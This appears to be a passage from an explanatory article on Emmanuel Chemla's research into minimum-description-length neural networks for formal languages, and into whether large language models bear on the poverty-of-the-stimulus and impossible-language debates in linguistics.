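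Dyck-2 was the clearest failure. A counter isn't enough here, because the network has to track which kinds of bracket are open and in what order. It needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Lan and his co-authors built such a network by hand from 23 units. Its description length was 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the best network the search found, even with twice the usual population. MDL therefore ranked the two networks correctly, and the search was at fault. The researchers suggested that a stack may be useless until it is complete, in which case the evolutionary search would not favor networks with only part of one.

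### A stricter test

Earlier studies had used different training sets and different definitions of success, so it was hard to tell which networks learned best. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, proposed a common score that is higher for models that learn from fewer strings and generalize to more. To score 10, a model must learn from 100 strings and then handle the next 10,000, while to score 2 it must learn from 500 and handle the next 2,000.

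All four models that Lan and colleagues tested scored 10 on aⁿbⁿ when they could make errors on 0.5% of the predictable steps. When no errors were allowed, the MDL network still scored 10, a network with an added memory device fell to 1, and the other two fell below 1. The MDL network was correct for every n up to 35,000, where the researchers stopped the test because it was taking too long.

But the MDL networks failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ and Dyck-2, even with the error margin. With that margin, the networks with added memory did better on the first two. The earlier search had found a provably correct network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but this time the search could use only three common functions for its units and ran once per configuration. So success with MDL depends heavily on the search and the functions available to it.

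### A correct network that training would reject

These MDL networks differ from standard ones in structure, search method and objective, so it is hard to tell how much the objective contributes to their success. To isolate its effect, Lan, Chemla and Katzir used an ordinary LSTM with three hidden units and a single language, aⁿbⁿ, in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). They set the network's weights by hand, following the method of Weiss and her colleagues, so that it counts correctly for any n.

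They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 its count had drifted enough that it accepted a string with one b missing. Its accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500 was 77.3%.

They also asked which of the two networks would score better on each objective. Many objectives include regularisation, a penalty meant to stop a network from memorising its examples. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 the sum of their squares. The table gives the lowest (best) score found at or near each network, using the weakest L1 and L2 penalties they tried.

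| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Error plus L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Error plus L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

L1 and L2 regularisation strongly favour the network that can't count properly. An LSTM has gates that control what enters and leaves its memory, and the count becomes inaccurate unless the gates are fully open or fully shut. The hand-built network achieves this with weights of 127 and above. The L2 penalty for a weight of 127 is its square, 16,129, although 127 takes few bits to encode. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. A network trained without regularisation or early stopping reached a slightly lower error than the correct one, 0.357, by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

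This is good evidence against L1 and L2, although a correct network with smaller weights could exist. The evidence for MDL is weaker. Lan and colleagues found that the hand-built network had the best MDL score in its neighbourhood, but they checked only a grid of points in a randomly chosen plane. Almost any small change to a round number produces a long fraction, so the hand-built network was almost certain to score best. They had also chosen 127 over 128 to save bits. They acknowledged that the check was not exhaustive and that a worse network with a better MDL score could exist.

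### Pushed away from the right answer

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), including Chemla, Katzir and Lan, extended the question from one language to several formal languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Their networks could in principle express perfect solutions, but training with L1, L2 or no regularisation pushed them away from those solutions. MDL regularisation selected perfect solutions over approximations.

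Under MDL, a network with a small error still scores better than an exact one if correcting the error would add more bits to the network than it saves on the data. More data should help, because the error adds bits with every additional string, while the saving on the network stays the same.

### Can this work at scale?

The 2021 search found networks with only 7 to 10 units, and their small size made the proofs possible. Nobody could trace every value by hand in a network with billions of weights. The languages were also chosen because their rules are fully known. English has no agreed complete grammar to compare a network with, so exactness would be much harder even to define.

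Description length also depends on the code. Someone has to decide that a step function takes 8 bits or that weights are fractions, and these decisions are a learning bias. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), at Google, proved that for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, there are codes that compress any dataset as well as any other code could, up to a constant, as the network's resources grow. This guarantees little for a network of fixed size. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a trained network's description length can be bounded using how well it predicted each item before learning from it.

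The biggest obstacle is still optimisation. The genetic algorithm scored billions of networks to learn languages with a handful of symbols, but failed to learn Dyck-2. Shaw and colleagues designed a version of MDL that gradient descent can use, and tested it on deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer with hand-set weights was 100% accurate on strings longer than those in training, and took about 870 bits to describe. From a random start, training with the same objective produced a network that took 2.8 million bits to describe and was 60.4% accurate, barely better than the 56.4% from standard training. In a simpler network, they found one likely cause, which was that training merged the separate clusters of weight values that allow a short description.

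## What does he think large language models show about innate knowledge of language?

In papers with Lan, Katzir and others, Chemla argues that large language models (LLMs) don't show that people can learn a language without innate knowledge of language. Some researchers have drawn that conclusion because LLMs, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece, now write fluently in many languages. Chemla thinks these successes are hard to interpret because engineers built the models to be good at language. He doesn't claim that LLMs prove innate knowledge is necessary, but he thinks they have given no good reason to abandon the idea of innate biases.

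### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued that people must have innate biases because they know more about their language than the input they received warrants. The best-known example is the English yes-or-no question. To turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, speakers move "can" to the front and say "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child could have guessed a simpler rule, to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, but that would produce "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Both rules give the right result for "The boy can dance". Children learn the correct rule even though, by an estimate cited in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), sentences that could show which rule is right make up less than 0.1% of speech to children.

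The weak point of the argument is that nobody knows exactly what conclusions the input supports. A linguist who searches for the crucial sentences may overlook indirect evidence that a good learner would use, or may count examples that a learner would dismiss as noise. Ideally, one would take a powerful learner with no bias towards the rule, give it what a child hears and see what it learns. Neural networks are the closest available approximation to such a learner.

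Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy used them this way to study sentences with words like "who" and "what". They concluded that several networks had learned the relevant rules from text, and that the argument therefore fails for this part of grammar. Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (*Linguistic Inquiry*, 2024).

### Gaps that need other gaps

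In "I know who you talked with yesterday", a phrase is missing after "with". Linguists call the empty place a gap, and "who" its filler. A sentence with one usually needs the other, so "I know that you talked with yesterday" (a gap without a filler) and "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" (a filler without a gap) are both ungrammatical.

An island is a part of a sentence in which speakers reject a gap even when there is a filler. The phrase "the question whether [gap] jumped" is an island, so "I know who the question whether jumped surprised Mary yesterday" is unacceptable. But sometimes a second gap elsewhere rescues the first:

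| Pattern | Unacceptable, with one gap | Acceptable, with two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to [gap] is going to annoy you soon | I know who John's talking to [gap] is going to annoy [gap] soon |
| Across-the-board movement | I know who John met [gap] recently and is going to annoy you soon | I know who John met [gap] recently and is going to annoy [gap] soon |

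In the first pattern, the gap inside the subject "John's talking to" depends on the later gap, so linguists call it parasitic. In the second pattern, "and" joins two phrases, and both must contain a gap left by "who".

Lan and colleagues tested seven models, all now several generations old. Two were trained on 8.6 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears in ten months. Two were trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, or about eight years' worth. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-j, were trained on the equivalent of 730 to 36,540 years of listening. All seven handled the simple gap and the island correctly. For the harder patterns, they generated 8,064 sets of parasitic-gap sentences and 6,624 sets of across-the-board sentences.

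They used two criteria. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", the grammatical next word is "soon", and "you" is ungrammatical. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high for words the model finds unlikely. The model's preference for the gap is

Δ = surprisal("you") − surprisal("soon")

A model succeeds by the direct criterion if Δ is above zero. GPT-3 succeeded on 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6% of the across-the-board sets. No other model exceeded 18.1% on the parasitic-gap sets or 30.1% on the across-the-board sets.

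But "you" is a very common word, and a model might give it a higher probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. The second criterion, the difference-in-differences, allows for this by comparing Δ with its value after "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", where "you" is correct. The model succeeds if Δ is higher after "who" than after "that", even if it gives "you" the higher probability both times. GPT-3 and GPT-j now did well, but GPT-2 scored below 80%. The Wikipedia transformer, whose training text was closer in size to a child's input, scored only 14.4% on parasitic gaps and 56.7% on across-the-board movement.

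These failures could mean that the text lacked the necessary evidence or that the models were poor learners. To find out, Lan and colleagues added 200 simple examples to the Wikipedia text and retrained that transformer. Its difference-in-differences scores rose to 65.5% and 97.2%. They took this as a tentative sign that the original text had too little evidence. They also noted that they had retrained the model from only one random seed, and that nobody can inspect such models well enough to know whether the original text held other evidence that a better learner could have used.

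Another problem with the retraining result is that the new examples, such as "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", closely resemble the test sentences. A model could improve by learning that "soon" tends to follow this kind of sentence when it contains "who", without learning anything about gaps. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that their criterion allows such shortcuts but set the matter aside. The direct score for parasitic gaps also rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%.

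### Were the tests fair?

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), at the University of Auckland, made the most direct challenge in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*. They noticed that "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which changes the sentence. Removing the ambiguous items raised GPT-2's score on the direct criterion only from 5.6% to 7.0%. On ten new sets with clearer subjects, such as "the story about", it scored 60% on the direct criterion and 80% on the difference-in-differences, but ten sets are too few to establish much.

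Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock made a stronger case in their second paper, *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025). They calculated that in the original sentences, GPT-2's surprisal was on average 11.5 bits lower for words like "you" than for words like "soon", which makes "you" roughly 3,000 times as probable. The direct criterion therefore mostly measured how common the words were. The low direct scores are weak evidence about grammar, so the argument has to rest on the difference-in-differences.

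GPT-2 scored 87.9% by that measure on 33 new sets. It also passed four simpler tests, which compared the surprisal of the same word after "who" and after "that". The researchers concluded that GPT-2 had learned more about parasitic gaps than Lan and colleagues had found. But a model could pass all four tests if it had learned only that "who" makes a later gap more likely, regardless of the first gap. And because GPT-2 learned from centuries' worth of text, its success would not show that a child's input is enough.

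### Smaller and newer models

Chemla and his co-authors returned to the question in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026), using eight models. Two of the models came from BabyLM, a project that trains models on 10 or 100 million words to approximate what a child hears. The team also tested a rule that rejects "Who did you say that loves Sue?" but accepts the same question without "that". The 11,308 utterances to children that earlier researchers had analysed included no questions of the first kind and only 13 of the second.

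Seven of the eight models usually preferred the ungrammatical option in all three patterns. The exception was Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3b, whose training text would take a child over 800,000 years to hear. However, this study used only the direct criterion, so the objection about common words applies to it too.

Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, training models on 10 to 100 million words, the scale of a child's input. They tested islands, yes-or-no questions, reflexives such as "herself", and the contraction "wanna". In one condition, they removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules for questions and reflexives. Transformers still did better than chance on all four with only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that learning such rules requires innate syntax, though children learned more efficiently than the models.

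The results varied a lot by pattern. On islands, transformers' accuracy rose from 68% with 10 million words to 82% with 100 million. On yes-or-no questions, the classic case, it fell from 56% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The benchmark doesn't include parasitic gaps or across-the-board movement, so it doesn't directly address Lan and colleagues' argument. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that an earlier test of BabyLM models showed partial learning of islands, which varied by island type.

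Much larger models have few of these difficulties. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in every part of Yang and colleagues' benchmark. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and good in Norwegian. Those scores are based on the model's answers to prompts instead of its probabilities, so they aren't comparable with those of Lan and colleagues. Still, the 2024 results don't show a limit on what LLMs can learn.

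But the argument is about whether a learner with no relevant bias could work out these rules from a child's input, not whether any learner could do so with enough text. A model that succeeds after being trained on trillions of words has had far more evidence than a child. Ziv and colleagues add that its training text may include linguistics papers that discuss the exact test sentences, and that developers train recent chatbots further with human guidance. A convincing success would have to come from a model with a realistic amount of input, and researchers would still have to ask what biases it started with.

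### No such thing as a general learner

Chemla took up that last question with the philosopher Ryan Nefdt in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024). They start from the fact that any set of examples is compatible with many languages. A learner with no preferences among those languages could only repeat its examples, so every learner, including an LLM, must have biases.

Chemla and Nefdt argue that an LLM's biases are partly specific to language, rather than a sort of default, because engineers optimise LLMs twice. The first optimisation is training, which researchers usually compare to a child learning a language. The second is the selection of models, which resembles evolution. Laboratories try out many designs, compare them on benchmarks, and develop the best ones further. Designs survive this process partly because they are good at language.

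The meaning of a benchmark result therefore changes over time. When researchers first test models on islands, success suggests that the knowledge is a by-product of learning to predict words. Once developers choose models by their scores on that test, doing well on it becomes one of the developers' goals, even if no model trains on it. The same could happen with parasitic gaps. Chemla and Nefdt say that to find out whether language needs special biases, one would have to sample learners at random from those without such biases and test whether they learn as people do from the same input. They knew of no attempt to do this.

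They also argue that LLMs learn too much. Researchers have found nonsense strings that get a model to name a country's capital more reliably than an English question does. A child who learns English doesn't also learn to respond to such strings. The model's biases must therefore differ from a child's, even when both give the same answers about ordinary sentences.

The argument about selection is right in principle, but it doesn't establish how much knowledge of language selection can build in. Choosing the best of a million random designs conveys only about 20 bits of information, far less than a grammar contains. Engineers also choose by insight and over many rounds, so the true figure is higher, but nobody has measured it. The argument is also weaker for older models such as GPT-2, which developers are unlikely to have selected for their handling of parasitic gaps.

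It also seems to conflict with Chemla's other work. If LLMs aren't neutral learners, it's unclear how he can use them to find out what a neutral learner would do. Lan and colleagues partly answer this by saying that any relevant biases in these models probably favour the patterns of human language, since developers wanted the models to capture those patterns. If a model with that advantage still fails, that is some evidence that a neutral learner would fail too, whereas a success might be due to the advantage.

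This asymmetry is reasonable, but it doesn't account for models that fail because their training method is poor. In Chemla's own research, ordinary training doesn't find the exact rule even for aⁿbⁿ, although the network could represent it. Chemla and Nefdt themselves write that neither failure nor success settles whether LLMs are relevant "without further qualification".

The two positions fit together best if neutrality is the opponents' assumption. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's argument required the models to be neutral and to succeed, so it fails if the models fail, even if they are neutral. Ziv and colleagues argue largely in this way. They treat LLMs as proxies for some more neutral theory of human language, and ask the supporters of such a theory to say what it is. But in the retraining experiment, Chemla and his co-authors went further and used a model's failure as evidence that the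 text was too poor. That inference requires the models to be reasonably good learners, which the researchers have not shown.

### Impossible languages

A second dispute is about "impossible languages", which by hypothesis violate innate linguistic biases, so that people couldn't acquire them naturally. One example is a language that places a marker exactly three words after each verb, since human grammars depend on phrases and don't count words in this way. Chomsky and others claimed in 2023 that LLMs learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so show nothing about human language.

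Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2 on English and on versions of English with the words shuffled, reversed or otherwise rearranged. During training, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the method to more languages and found a similar tendency, with exceptions.

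This method relies on the fact that a perfect predictor would do equally well on a language and on any reversible rearrangement of it. If GPT-2 learns one more easily, the difference must come from its own biases. If those biases match the human ones, perhaps people don't need special biases for language either.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test with nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, and compared each with six altered versions. The natural language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892).

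| Change | Natural version easier |
|---|---|
| Swap each pair of neighbouring words | 8 of 9 |
| Reverse the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swap the first and third words | 2 of 9 |
| The other three: shuffle by a fixed rule for each sentence length, reverse only the end, or put a marker three words after each verb | 16 of 27 |

The total hides large differences between the types of change. GPT-2 nearly always did worse when neighbouring words were swapped, but usually did slightly better when the first and third words were swapped, which leaves most of the sentence intact. If the study had included more changes of the first kind, the total would have favoured natural languages. In many comparisons the two learning curves almost coincided, but the comparison still counted for one side. So the study shows that GPT-2 has no consistent preference across this mix of changes, but it doesn't rule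 out relevant preferences.

Ziv and colleagues also compared whole sets of languages. Perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than every version of the other seven languages. If ease of learning explained which languages exist, the natural ones should have grouped together. However, languages differ in how much information each word carries, which affects perplexity whether or not a language is natural.

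Several differences in method could explain why the studies disagree. Kallini and colleagues used only English and trained several models on each version, while the computing time that Ziv and colleagues report suggests one run each. Ziv and colleagues also split text into words the same way in every language, whereas the earlier studies used a ready-made tokenizer for each. The training data and settings differed too. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that a good measure of human learning biases shouldn't depend on them so heavily. This criticism of the method is fair, and it applies as much to their own negative result as to the earlier positive ones.

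The debate has since turned to what the experiments can show. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that the languages GPT-2 had most trouble learning were random shuffles, or used a different shuffle for each sentence length. Any learner would struggle with those, so GPT-2's difficulty isn't evidence of human-like biases. Other impossible languages are easy for LLMs to learn, and Bowers and Mitchell think this is enough to rule LLMs out as models of human learning. Against this, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learned natural language far better than a reversed version, but the comparison used only one training run for each.

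In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) question the use of probabilities altogether. Eight newer models assigned a lower probability to "a glass of cold laptops", which is grammatical but absurd, than to the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold". A low probability therefore doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. Comparing sentences that differ only in grammar partly avoids this problem.

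In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) now describe the evidence from Chemla's group as more mixed than the earlier findings, and they consider mismatches between models and people useful too. They propose changing the design of models until the models better separate possible from impossible languages, then asking what the successful designs have in common with people. By Chemla and Nefdt's reasoning, such a model could suggest what the human biases are, but it couldn't show that people lack them, because its designers would have selected it to behave as if it had them.

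Kallini and colleagues compared a marker right next to the verb with one a fixed number of words away, so the impossible rule also put the marker farther from the verb. The linguist Tim Hunter argues that the test should instead compare a rule that counts words with one that depends on phrases, with the marker away from the verb in both cases.
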